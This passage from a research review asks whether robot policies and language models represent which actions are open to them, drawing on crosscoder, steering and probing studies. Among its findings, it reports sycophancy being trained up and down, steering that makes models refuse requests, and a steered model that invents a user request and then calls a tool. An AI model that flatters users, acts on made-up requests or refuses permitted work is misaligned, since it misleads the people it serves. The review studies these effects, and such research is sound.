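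AffordanceVLA raised π0's score on LIBERO from 94.4% to 95.8%. The gain was larger, from 45.5% to 62.9%, on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting, camera position and layout. Much of that improvement came from trials with a different camera position or robot starting position, and Yu and colleagues credit it mainly to additional, more varied robot data. Plain π0.5, which had no such affordance training, scored 84.2% on LIBERO-Plus.

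To separate the effect of affordances from the effect of data, the experiment included a version of π0 trained on the same additional robot data without affordances. It scored 92.4% on LIBERO, compared with 95.8% for the full system. On CALVIN, a benchmark where the robot attempts five tasks in a row, it completed 3.93 on average, compared with 4.33. This control is fairer, although it lacked the full system's 8.8 million earlier examples and extra network.

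LIBERO-Plus also complicates the claim that policies depend on fixed positions. Plain π0 still succeeded in 72.7% of trials with a changed layout, although it failed completely on the benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite. How much a policy depends on positions evidently varies with how the test changes the layout.

### Are affordances missing or just unused?

Ordinary training may leave affordances weakly represented, but the ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, suggest that this explains only part of these gains. Wang and colleagues tested four versions of their system.

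| Version of Afford-VLA | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| No affordances | 95.4% |
| Predicts regions but does not pass them to the action network | 95.9% |
| Passes regions from an outside model to the action network | 96.5% |
| Predicts regions and passes them to the action network | 97.4% |

Without the direct connection, learning to predict the regions added only half a percentage point. It should have helped more if the main problem were a weak representation. Most of the gain depended on giving the action network the information in a form it could use. However, scores were so close to 100% that no version had much room to improve.

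AffordanceVLA's performance also depended on how its parts were connected. When Yu and colleagues prevented its three kinds of prediction from exchanging information, but kept the data and training objectives the same, success on LIBERO fell to 90.3%, lower than the control with no affordance training. When they trained the affordance network on its 8.8 million examples and then froze it, success fell to 67.1%, so information about where people and robots touch things was evidently not enough for good control.

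AffordVLA is better evidence that the representation is weak, because it changes only the policy's internal features and still improves performance. Kong and colleagues also compared maps of visual attention, which show the parts of an image that a layer draws on most. With the teacher, attention was concentrated on handles, openings and points of contact rather than spread over whole objects and the background. But these maps don't show what a layer encodes, and a layer could encode a handle's location without concentrating attention on it.

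Kong and colleagues also found that giving π0.5 the affordance regions as an additional image made it worse at most real-world tasks. They suggest that the extra image disrupted the visual features π0.5 had learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that regions from an outside model helped slightly, but the two teams supplied the regions differently.

Some policies probably start with much of this information. OpenVLA-OFT's image encoder includes DINOv2, and as described earlier, linear probes on DINOv2's activations can identify the parts of objects that support different actions. A direct test would be to train the same probe on a vision-language model, on an ordinary policy built from it, and on a policy with affordance supervision. If the ordinary policy scored as well as the supervised one, the supervision must have improved how the policy uses the information.

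### Before and after robot training

Comparing a model with its earlier version gives some evidence about what action training changes. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) tracks π0 as it learns from demonstrations. At first, the model's representations formed clear clusters by task, such as picking up a spoon or closing a cabinet. Training on actions alone gradually eroded these clusters. The model tended to do better in unfamiliar conditions when more of this structure remained.

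If training on action outputs led a network to organize situations by kind of action, we would expect the opposite result. This result fits the earlier point that training on motor commands does little to make a network represent two grasps in different places similarly. It may also be because fine-tuning uses far fewer and less varied examples than pretraining.

Robot training also seems to weaken grouping by object category. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) compares ordinary robot training of OpenVLA and π0 with a method designed to protect what they learned in pretraining. The models trained with the protective method formed tighter and better separated clusters when given everyday photographs from ten categories. But a network can lose this grouping without starting to group objects by affordance.

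*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) finds a more limited change. For a version of π0 that outputs tokens, it lists the tokens that each unit in certain layers promotes most, before and after fine-tuning on robot demonstrations. Nearly all the most significant changes involved action tokens, and the effect on words was modest. This is compatible with the loss of task clusters, because the distances between activations could change even if the units promoted the same words as before. *Action QFormer* (2026) argues that a model needs action training to form representations suitable for control, but that this training can also disrupt the representations that support language and object recognition.

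None of these comparisons involves reward. Oh and colleagues compared policies before and after reinforcement learning in simulation. By combining weights from before and after training, they found that most of the improvement in π0.5 came from a small set of components they call timestep modules. These modules receive only τ, which indicates how far the action expert has got in turning noise into commands, so they don't receive the image, the instruction or the robot's progress.

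| Model and benchmark | Before reward training | After | Only timestep modules from after | Only other weights from after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2% | 89.1% | 87.5% | 49.4% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.2% | 69.6% | 54.6% |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 62.7% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4% | 90.3% | 61.3% | 57.9% |

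The way these modules work limits what reward could have changed through them. At each layer of π0.5's action expert, they turn the normalized activations h into

(1 + s) ⊙ h + b,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number, and s and b depend only on τ. Adding the same b in every scene leaves the difference between two scenes' activations unchanged at that point, and s stretches or shrinks the activations in the same way for every scene. Later layers may respond differently to the adjusted activations, so some regrouping is still possible. But the modules can't learn to recognize a new affordance by themselves, because they have no access to the scene. Most of π0.5's gain from reward therefore probably came from changing how it moves, with little change to how it sorts situations.

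Reward training also changed the timestep modules in far fewer independent directions than ordinary imitation did, typically 6 to 30 instead of 250 to 650. Ordinary imitation uses every value of τ between 0 and 1, while reward training uses only the few values at which the robot computes its commands. When Oh and colleagues trained by imitation at just those few values, the changes were similarly restricted, so the restriction is not specific to reward.

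In GR00T N1.5, by contrast, the timestep modules alone recovered about a fifth of the gain from reward training, and the other weights alone about a tenth, so most of the improvement required both. Reward training might have changed how this model represents what it sees. One could test this by comparing its activations for pairs of scenes before and after reward training, with an equally long period of imitation training as the control.

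## Does reward training rebuild a language model's representations or reuse them?

In the robot policy π0.5, reward training seemed to change how the arm moves more than how the policy categorizes its visual input. Something similar could happen in language models, which learn to predict a huge amount of text before they receive any reward. Reward might lead a model to form new representations, perhaps of what it can do, or only change how much it uses the ones it already has.

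### One dictionary for two models

A single number in a network's activations rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder makes activations easier to interpret by rewriting them as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. But two dictionaries trained separately may divide the same information differently. So if researchers train one dictionary on a model before reward training and another afterwards, differences between the dictionaries don't necessarily mean the model's representations changed.

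A crosscoder solves this by fitting one dictionary to both models. For each token, it reads both models' activations and computes a single list of feature strengths f. It then tries to rebuild each model's activations from that list:

â(base) = D(base) f + c(base)

â(tuned) = D(tuned) f + c(tuned).

Feature k has one column in D(base) and another in D(tuned), which are the directions it adds to each model's activations. Training minimizes the reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compare the sizes of the two columns:

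score = |Dₖ(tuned)| / (|Dₖ(base)| + |Dₖ(tuned)|).

A feature scores 0 if it is found only in the base model, 0.5 if it contributes equally to both models, and 1 if it is found only in the tuned model.

This score ignores direction, so a feature could score 0.5 even if training had changed its direction. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore also uses angles to identify shared features that training has redirected. The score can also be wrong about which features are shared. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses cases where the sparsity penalty makes a feature look specific to one model when both contain it.

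### Imitation and reward on the same problems

Shi and colleagues trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy of each model was trained by supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation in which it learned to predict correct worked solutions written by a larger model. The other was trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each problem and makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct.

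The table shows accuracy in percent on one mathematics test and two tests of general knowledge.

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, after imitation | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, after reward | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after imitation | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after reward | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

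Both methods made the models much better at mathematics, but imitation damaged some of their other abilities. The crosscoders, which read each model's middle layer, also showed more change after imitation. Most features scored near 0.5 after either kind of training, but imitation also produced many above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and left others near 0, which means the model had largely lost them. Reward produced few features at either extreme. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and again when they fitted one crosscoder to the base, imitation-trained and reward-trained models together.

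Reward training left most of the base model's features in place, but it is less clear that reward was the reason. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times higher for imitation than for reward training. The imitating model also learned to reproduce another model's writing, while the reward-trained model learned from its own answers. A model that imitated its own correct answers might keep just as many features without any reward. The crosscoders also covered only the middle layer, so they would have missed new features near the output.

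Shi and colleagues also found that the 50 features most specific to the imitation-trained model were largely settled early in training, whereas the top 50 for the reward-trained model kept changing until near the end. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn that crosscoders trained this way can learn different features. Chance can also easily reshuffle the top 50 when hardly any features are clearly specific to one model.

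### Switching features on and off

The reward-trained models had improved at questions unrelated to mathematics, and Shi and colleagues looked for the features responsible. They selected features that were more active in the reward-trained model than in the base model on questions that only the reward-trained model got right. Fifty features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B met this test on all five sets of questions.

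Setting these features to zero made the reward-trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the model and test. Setting them to a high value in the base models made those models answer 13% to 56% correctly. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not activate it.

The choice of questions weakens this evidence. The base model had got every one wrong, so any disturbance that changed its answers at random would have produced some correct ones. On PIQA, a test that played no part in selecting the features, the gains were 28% and 33%. But PIQA questions have only two options, so any change to the base model's answer made it correct. Similarly, the reward-trained model could only get worse, because it had answered every question correctly. Changing random features by the same amount would show how much of the effect is specific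 to the selected ones.

### Old features, new groupings

Reward training can change which situations a model represents as similar, even if it adds no features. Suppose a model has one feature for blue walls, with strength 3, and one for doors that open, with strength 1. Two rooms that differ only in wall colour are 3 units apart in the model's representation, and two that differ only in whether the door opens are 1 unit apart, so the model groups rooms mainly by colour. If training swaps the two strengths, the model groups rooms mainly by whether the door opens.

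A crosscoder would give the door feature a score of 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75, which is below 0.8. A model can therefore keep its features but change which ones organize its representation. Shi and colleagues found that most scores were near 0.5 in the layer they studied, which makes a reorganization this large less likely there. But they did not measure the distances between situations, so a few strongly amplified features could still have changed how the situations were grouped.

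### A feature for calling tools

Mathematics problems don't require a model to act on anything outside its own text. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained with reward to call software tools. They trained 48 crosscoders on this model and its base model. In 36 of the crosscoders, they reserved part of the dictionary for each model and let the two share the rest.

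In one of these crosscoders, amplifying a single feature reserved for the reward-trained model raised that model's rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. The feature responds to the markers and standard phrases that surround a tool call, so it seems to concern the format of the call more than the purpose of any tool. Amplifying 38 shared features raised the rate by nearly as much, 62.5 points.

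When Shportko and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the model named a suitable tool in 6.8% of cases on average, up from zero, but never produced the required format. They infer that the shared features carry some of the information about which tool to use, and that the format depends on features specific to the reward-trained model.

These crosscoders can't show how many features reward training created, because the researchers fixed the number reserved for each model in advance. The reserved features formed a distinct cluster. But when the researchers trained a crosscoder without reserved features, the features that contributed most to the reward-trained model were mixed in with the rest.

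In one example, the prompt listed seven tools but contained no clear request, and the model asked what the user wanted. With the feature amplified, the model instead invented a user who wanted to split a list into chunks of two, then called the tool for splitting lists. The scoring counted this as a success because the tool was on the list. The same seven tools were available both times, so the feature affected whether the model called a tool, not which tools it could call. It behaves like part of a decision to act rather than a representation of an affordance.

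### How many directions a model uses

Another way to compare stages of training is to measure how widely a model's activations spread out. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, did this with a measure called RankMe. They collected the last-layer activations for the final token of many texts and found the main directions in which these vary. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, then

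RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

RankMe is 2 when two directions each have half the variance. It falls to 1.38 when one has 90% and the other 10%, because the model is mostly using one direction.

During pretraining, this number fell sharply, rose two- to threefold, then fell again. The researchers next followed Tülu 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model, through three further stages of training. The number of directions the model used rose during supervised fine-tuning and then during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one that people preferred. It fell during the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, and the model's responses also became less varied.

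We would expect RankMe to fall if reward made the model merge situations that call for the same action, as in action collapse. But RankMe depends only on how variance is distributed across directions, and rotating all the activations doesn't change it. So it can't show which situations have moved closer together, or whether the model has replaced its old features with new ones. The same model also went through the three stages in sequence, so the effect of reward may depend on the earlier stages.

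A model's performance may also depend on information that accounts for little of the variance in its activations, as with Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature. OLMo-2 7B, another model in the study, answered 97.0% of SciQ questions correctly. Its accuracy was still 96.6% after the ten highest-variance directions were removed from its activations, but fell to 15.5% when only those ten were kept.

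### Rewriting or reweighting

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, tested whether training changes the directions associated with a behaviour. They studied two behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, repeating the same text and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). For each behaviour, they selected the units that best distinguished texts with it from texts without it, and found the main directions in which those units' activations varied. They then trained the model to show more or less of the behaviour and compared the new directions with the old.

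If the columns of U₀ and U₁ are r perpendicular directions of length 1 from before and after training, the overlap is

S = ‖U₀ᵀU₁‖² / r,

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. S is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if those spaces are at right angles. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average overlap of 0.745 and an average angle of 25°. DPO gave 0.939 and 8°. When DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, the directions stayed far from the original ones.

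Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the representation of a behaviour, while reward optimization mostly reweights it. But their controlled comparison used DPO for reward optimization. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so the comparison did not test agentic training.

DPO may also have changed the directions less because it changed the behaviour less. On the study's two sycophancy scores, the DPO model trained to be more sycophantic got 0.370 and 0.474, close to the 0.342 and 0.436 of the one trained to be less sycophantic. The two models trained with supervised fine-tuning were much further apart, at 0.886 and 0.646 for the more sycophantic one and 0.442 and 0.330 for the other.

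In Li and colleagues' study, DPO resembled supervised fine-tuning more than reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible, since a model could start using more directions overall while the directions for sycophancy stay the same. But they make it risky to treat DPO as a substitute for learning from reward.

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tracked how training changes the region of activation space that each concept occupies, such as a kind of object or a unit of time. Training an image network from scratch moved these regions at every depth they examined. When they trained Qwen2-VL to answer questions about pictures with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, the regions' central directions moved almost entirely in the last layer, by about 13°. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 mathematics problems with GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, most regions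 hardly changed in any layer. One exception was the region for "minute", which became narrower in a late layer.

A network that starts from random weights has to learn all its representations, so it would change more than a pretrained one under almost any method. The mathematics training raised accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.6%, so there is little improvement for a change in representation to explain. For Qwen2-VL, the fitted regions barely separated pictures that showed an object from pictures that did not, so they are a poor guide to how the model groups visual inputs.

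### A maze without good or bad associations

The best evidence that reward can draw on an existing representation comes from *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026). They wanted an environment in which nothing seemed good or bad until the rewards made it so, so they built mazes from three kinds of emoji tile. Reaching a triangular ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a penalty, and receipts were neutral. At each step, a language model chose one of four directions.

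After reinforcement learning had made the models good at the maze, the researchers extracted two vectors from their activations. Let G, M and P be the average activations when the model's choice leads to a rewarded, punished or neutral tile. As *How's it going?* describes, the reward vector is

G − (M + P)/2.

The punishment vector is M − (G + P)/2. It pointed in nearly the opposite direction to the reward vector, as one would expect if the models represented reward and punishment as two ends of one scale.

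Part of this result could come from the formulas. If the averages G, M and P were equally far apart, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of −0.5 even without any such scale. The researchers therefore also computed G − P and M − P, which would have a cosine similarity of +0.5 in that case. These vectors pointed in opposite directions too, so the result doesn't depend on the original formulas.

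The researchers then tested the vectors on text unrelated to mazes. The punishment vector made words for failure and impossibility more likely and aligned with the model's representations of negative emotions. Adding it to the activations, a technique called steering, led models to describe their own state negatively, refuse requests, express uncertainty and repeatedly abandon lines of reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. When models answered mathematics and general knowledge questions, their activations lay further towards the reward end for correct answers than for incorrect ones, even when the models were equally confident.

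Steering also worked on models never trained on the maze, including some that had only been pretrained. Vectors extracted for the same tiles before maze training showed little of this structure, so the training apparently linked the tiles to a scale the models already had. Swapping the rewarded and punished emoji did not change the effects. Han and colleagues call this scale a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

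Learning which tiles to approach and which to avoid may be enough to recruit the welfare axis, without reward. The ICML conference version of *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that the effects largely persist when supervised fine-tuning replaces reinforcement learning.

Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, repeated the experiment with a reward of 20, a penalty of 10 and a further penalty of 0.1 per step. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the two vectors in the later layers was +0.15 early in training and −0.86 after the model had mastered the maze. In Qwen3-4B it was −0.54, close to the −0.5 that three equally spaced averages would give. It was +0.09 in a Llama model that never mastered the maze. A model may therefore have to master the maze before the axis appears in its responses to the tiles, though three models are too few to be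 sure.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found something similar in Qwen3-8B without training it on a new task. They built a value axis from synthetic examples of reinforcement learning placed in the prompt. The model's position on this axis differed between high and low stated confidence, and between correct and corrupted code. Steering the model towards high value made it less likely to correct itself.

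Both axes represent value, not affordances. The model can move in the same four directions at every step of the maze, but its activations shift towards one end of the axis if the move it chooses leads to a ruler and towards the other end if it leads to a card index. The punishment vector's link to words for impossibility comes closest to an affordance. But a representation of affordances would have to distinguish actions that fail from actions that succeed with bad results, as in Khetarpal and colleagues' coffee machine example.

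### Building an agent or selecting from a simulator

Some writers describe a language model trained only on prediction as a simulator, which can continue a text in the voices of many characters without pursuing a goal of its own. They expect reinforcement learning to add agentic processing, meaning computation that selects actions to reach a goal. They expect this processing to appear mainly in the later layers and to use the simulator's representations in the earlier ones. Many later computations depend on each early representation, so changing one to help with a new task could make the model worse at other tasks. They also expect agentic processing to take up a growing share of the network as reinforcement learning continues.

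Tang and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL fit this prediction, since the changes were concentrated in the last layer. Shportko and colleagues' results fit it less well, because the relevant features were not confined to the end of the network. In seven of the nine layers they tested, single features for the reward-trained model increased tool calls by at least 35 points. Tang and colleagues also checked Qwen2-VL at several points during its reward training. The last layer kept changing while the earlier ones stayed close to their original state, so the share did not appear to grow during this run. A much longer run might give a different result.

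Others think that reinforcement learning mostly selects among representations the model already has. The welfare axis is the clearest case, because it worked in models that had never received a reward. Shi and colleagues found that most features survive reward training, which supports this view but does not rule out new features in later layers. Qwen grouped maze locations by best move in a maze it had only read about, which also supports this view, although earlier reward training may have contributed to the grouping.

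The two views are partly compatible, because reward training could add a small amount of new processing in the later layers that chooses an action using representations inherited from pretraining. They differ more about the effects of much longer training on tasks that require many actions. Most of these studies used models with eight billion parameters or fewer and trained them on mathematics, short questions or a small maze.

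Those tasks hardly require a model to learn new affordances. It can always write the next line of a mathematics solution, even a wrong one, and it has the same four choices throughout the maze. But a model that spends hours repairing software meets commands that fail, files it can't open and tools that work only after some other step. Its reward depends on telling these situations apart, so training is more likely to strengthen features that represent which actions are possible, or to form new ones if pretraining didn't supply them.

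Researchers could test this by saving checkpoints throughout such a training run and fitting crosscoders at several depths. For comparison, they would need a second model trained to imitate the first model's successful attempts, with a similar overall change in its weights. If features for failed and available actions grew stronger in both models, the cause would probably be experience of using tools. If they grew stronger only in the first model, the cause would more likely be reward or the failed attempts. A third model trained to predict the results of all the attempts could help separate those two explanations.

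## Do tool-using language agents represent which actions are open to them?

Language agents act by calling tools, such as a command that runs a program or a function that cancels an order. For an online shop's agent, a refund is an affordance if the shop's system has a refund tool, the agent has permission to use it, the tool's preconditions hold (for instance, the customer has paid), and the call would return the money. A refund to a closed bank account would fail only the last condition.

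### The model and the software around it

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides a language agent into a model, which produces text, and a runtime, ordinary software that turns the text into actions. The essay names the boundary between them after Descartes's division between mind and body. The runtime determines which tools exist and when the agent stops, enforces permissions, and retries failed calls. While the agent is working, the model has access to this information only if the runtime writes it into the prompt.

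The prompt normally lists the tools, so a probe that detects whether a refund tool exists may only be detecting its mention in that list. Permissions may not appear in the prompt, in which case a probe can detect them only if the model learned the rule in training or has already had a call rejected. The model often has to work out preconditions from the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls.

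Some evidence suggests that even reward-trained models rely on the tool list. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with reward to choose among tools described in the prompt. The model handled reworded descriptions, but its returns collapsed when the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the tools.

The cut concerns how an agent runs, so the model on one side of it may have been trained by prediction, reward or both. But the essay argues that reinforcement learning on tool use can move some of the runtime's logic into the model. If refunds above a certain sum always failed during training, the model could learn to stop attempting them, even if no prompt mentioned the limit. A model trained only on text would have no way to learn that limit.

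Software can also make it unnecessary for a model to know which actions are available. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, gave a model separate outputs for actions such as pressing a calculator's buttons. Once the model enters the calculator, the system assigns probabilities only to the calculator's actions. The agent therefore never attempts an unavailable action, whether or not its activations distinguish available actions from unavailable ones.

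### What a request requires

An agent has to recognize what a request requires before it can tell whether it has the right tool. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models encode these requirements before they begin to answer. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. A request to find this month's bills and pay the largest involves all three.

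Linear probes on four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters were trained on 1,600 requests and tested on 920 others. The probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Classifiers that used only the text of the request, without these models, scored 83% to 86%, so most of the information was easy to read from the wording.

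The probes' advantage over the text classifiers was larger on 220 requests with misleading wording. One of these mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests that the model must look up live inventory, but the requested number is already in the text. The probes scored 58% to 62% on this set, and the text classifiers scored 36% to 39%. The models therefore seem to encode more than the surface wording, though less reliably when the wording is misleading.

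These labels describe the request, not the agent's situation. For example, paying a bill changes something in the world whether or not the agent has a payment tool. Choo and colleagues state that they did not test tool availability or permissions, or whether the models use this information when they choose tools. To recognize affordances, an agent would also have to compare what the request requires with what it can do.

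### Whether to call a tool

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six Qwen3 and Llama models answer questions without tools. They labelled a question as needing a tool for a given model if that model got it wrong. The questions involved arithmetic, facts and procedures such as tracing a computer program. Probes trained on 900 questions had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on 2,250 others. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random question that needs a tool than to a random one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

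In one sense this label is an affordance, because it records whether answering directly would work for a particular model. One model may be able to do a long multiplication that another can't. But a probe that detected only how hard a question is would also do well. The probes still scored 0.83 to 0.96 within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, so they did more than tell those levels apart. A stricter test would use questions that one model can answer and another can't, and check whether each model's probe correctly predicts which ones that model can answer.

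The models' choices often didn't match what they could do. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy questions, most of which models can answer directly. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains one probe for whether a model needs a tool and another for whether it will call one. In nearly every model, the second probe correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.4 or higher across many layers and positions.

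In longer tasks, the need for a tool is harder to read from a model's representations. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) labelled each step of recorded multi-step tasks by whether the next action was a tool call. Their probes on sparse-autoencoder features predicted the label correctly on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Always guessing "tool" would have been correct on about 52% and 51%. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate than those on the features.

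When GPT-OSS itself worked through the recorded tasks, it left out 34.2% of the necessary tool calls, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. The probe detected a similar share, 74%, of all steps that needed a tool in the test set. This suggests that it detects whether the task requires a tool, rather than whether the model is about to call one.

Tatsat and Shater also trained a probe to rate the risk of the next call as low, medium or high, though risk is separate from affordance. The probe's accuracy was 90.3% for GPT-OSS, but always guessing "low" would have scored 88.8%.

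### Which tool, and whether it is the wrong one

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over two or three example requests per tool. They predicted that the model would call the tool whose average was most similar to its activations on a new request. They also tried to switch the model from one tool to another by adding the difference between the two tools' averages to its activations. In eight instruction-tuned models, this worked for 56% to 78% of pairs from a list of 15 tools.

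All 15 tools were listed throughout, and most of the tools the researchers steered towards did not suit the request. Like the Sokoban agent's arrows, the averages therefore influence what the agent does and don't just mark what is possible.

Wu and colleagues also used a benchmark of tool calls to compare some models before and after instruction tuning. The table shows how often each model wrote the correct tool's name and how often the correct tool could be identified from its activations.

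| Model | Writes the correct tool | Activations identify the correct tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 5% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90% | 53% |

Tuning greatly improved the tool calls but did not consistently make the correct tool easier to decode from the activations. The activations may reflect only the topic of the request, so this result does not establish that the base models already represented which tool to use. A small text encoder that saw the request but not the tool list identified the correct tool 81% of the time. A request about rain resembles other requests about weather, whether or not the model has a weather tool.

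To test whether the activations held information beyond a request's topic, the researchers listed the same tools in two different orders and examined requests where the model's answer changed. In Gemma 3 4B, the last layer matched the answer for the current order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times, which is evidence that its activations contain information about the model's own choice. The two counts were equal in Qwen 3 4B, and were 92 and 80 in Llama 3.1 8B. Both orders contained the same tools, so even Gemma's result concerns which tool the model chose rather than which tools were available.

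Similar activations for two tools can also indicate that a call will be wrong. Wu and colleagues used the gap between the two best-matching tools to predict errors, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 in three models. Most of this predictive power came from differences between the tool lists. Whether a list had at least two tools with example requests predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, without using a model. Among lists that did, the gap's AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.63. Each model made only 10 to 19 errors.

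*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 86.4% accuracy at detecting faulty tool calls, including calls to the wrong tool and calls with bad arguments. A call to the wrong tool can still be possible, so detecting these faults doesn't by itself show that the model represents which actions are open to it.

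### Calls that depend on earlier calls

A tool call often depends on an earlier one. For example, an agent may need to look up a customer's number before it can open the customer's order. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent and labelled each pair of calls by whether the later one reused something from the earlier one's output. A linear probe on the model's residual stream predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.869. A baseline that used only the calls' positions scored 0.792, and one that also used overlapping text and tool names scored 0.830. Adding activations from an untrained copy of the model to the position baseline lowered its score.

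In a further experiment, Sun and Kazakov came close to changing a precondition. They replayed 185 recorded sequences with all the calls fixed, but replaced one tool's result with an empty one. This substantially changed the dependencies that the probe detected (effect size 0.70), while swapping one identifier for another of the same type had almost no effect (0.02). So the probe responds to whether an earlier call supplied information, but hardly at all to its content.

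However, the probe compares calls that the agent has already made, so it can't show whether the agent represents a future call as possible. The representation also had no visible influence on behaviour. Copying activations from another run into the model shifted the probe's later readings slightly but never changed the agent's next call.

*Represented but Not Used* (2026) trains a linear probe in a grid world to predict the value of each of the four moves before the agent takes one. Each value is based on the distance that would remain to the goal. The paper excludes moves that would take the agent off the grid, because they lead to no state and so have no value. This makes sense for a study of value, but a probe for affordances would need those moves. Emami and colleagues included invalid actions in their study of planning models that had learned by imitation, but their probe read each action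 only after it had appeared in the text.

### Before and after agentic training

No study here probes the same model for its available actions before and after agentic training. Most of the studies used ready-made instruction-tuned models, whose training combines several methods and may include rewards for using tools. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, but did not establish which stage of training builds the mechanism for using tools.

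A few studies make part of this comparison. The feature that Shportko and colleagues found in a reward-trained tool-calling model concerned the format of a call, not which calls were possible. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) compares a model before and after reward training on mathematics problems. After training, the model made more calls to missing or unsuitable tools, and its representations of tool-related inputs had changed more than its others. This suggests that reward can make a model worse at recognizing its affordances when the training tasks don't involve tools. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also studies reward training on mathematics and finds changes concentrated in late layers.

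Allchin reports the closest result for an agent, in a task where a hidden state determines which action will work. After reward training, probes on a language model read the state with an accuracy 0.30 to 0.43 above chance, about the same as before training. But the model had barely learned the task. Its reward ended at 53% of the best possible in two runs and 27% in the third, so there was little improvement that a new representation could explain.

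*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares only the behaviour of a software-repair agent before and after reinforcement learning. The share of tool calls that returned an error rose from 31.6% to 35.8%. The reward-trained agent also explored more, which involves trying calls that may fail, so the increase doesn't show that it had become worse at judging what would work. The same two models would be good first candidates for probing.

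### A test with a hidden precondition

Agents have had particular trouble with unstated conditions. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models in simulated environments. The models succeeded at 85% to 96% of tasks when the instruction fully specified the action, but at only 29% to 53% when the action's feasibility depended on something the instruction left out. Newer models may do better, but the contrast suggests that a probing experiment should vary whether the instruction states the conditions an action depends on.

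A simulated shop would be enough for this test. The agent has tools to print a shipping label, add a gift note and cancel an order, and the tool list includes the rule that an order can't be cancelled once its label is printed. In one transcript, the agent prints a label for order A and adds a gift note to order B. In a matched transcript, it prints the label for B and adds the note to A. Each call returns only "done". The customer then asks when order A will arrive, and the probe must predict whether the agent could still cancel order A.

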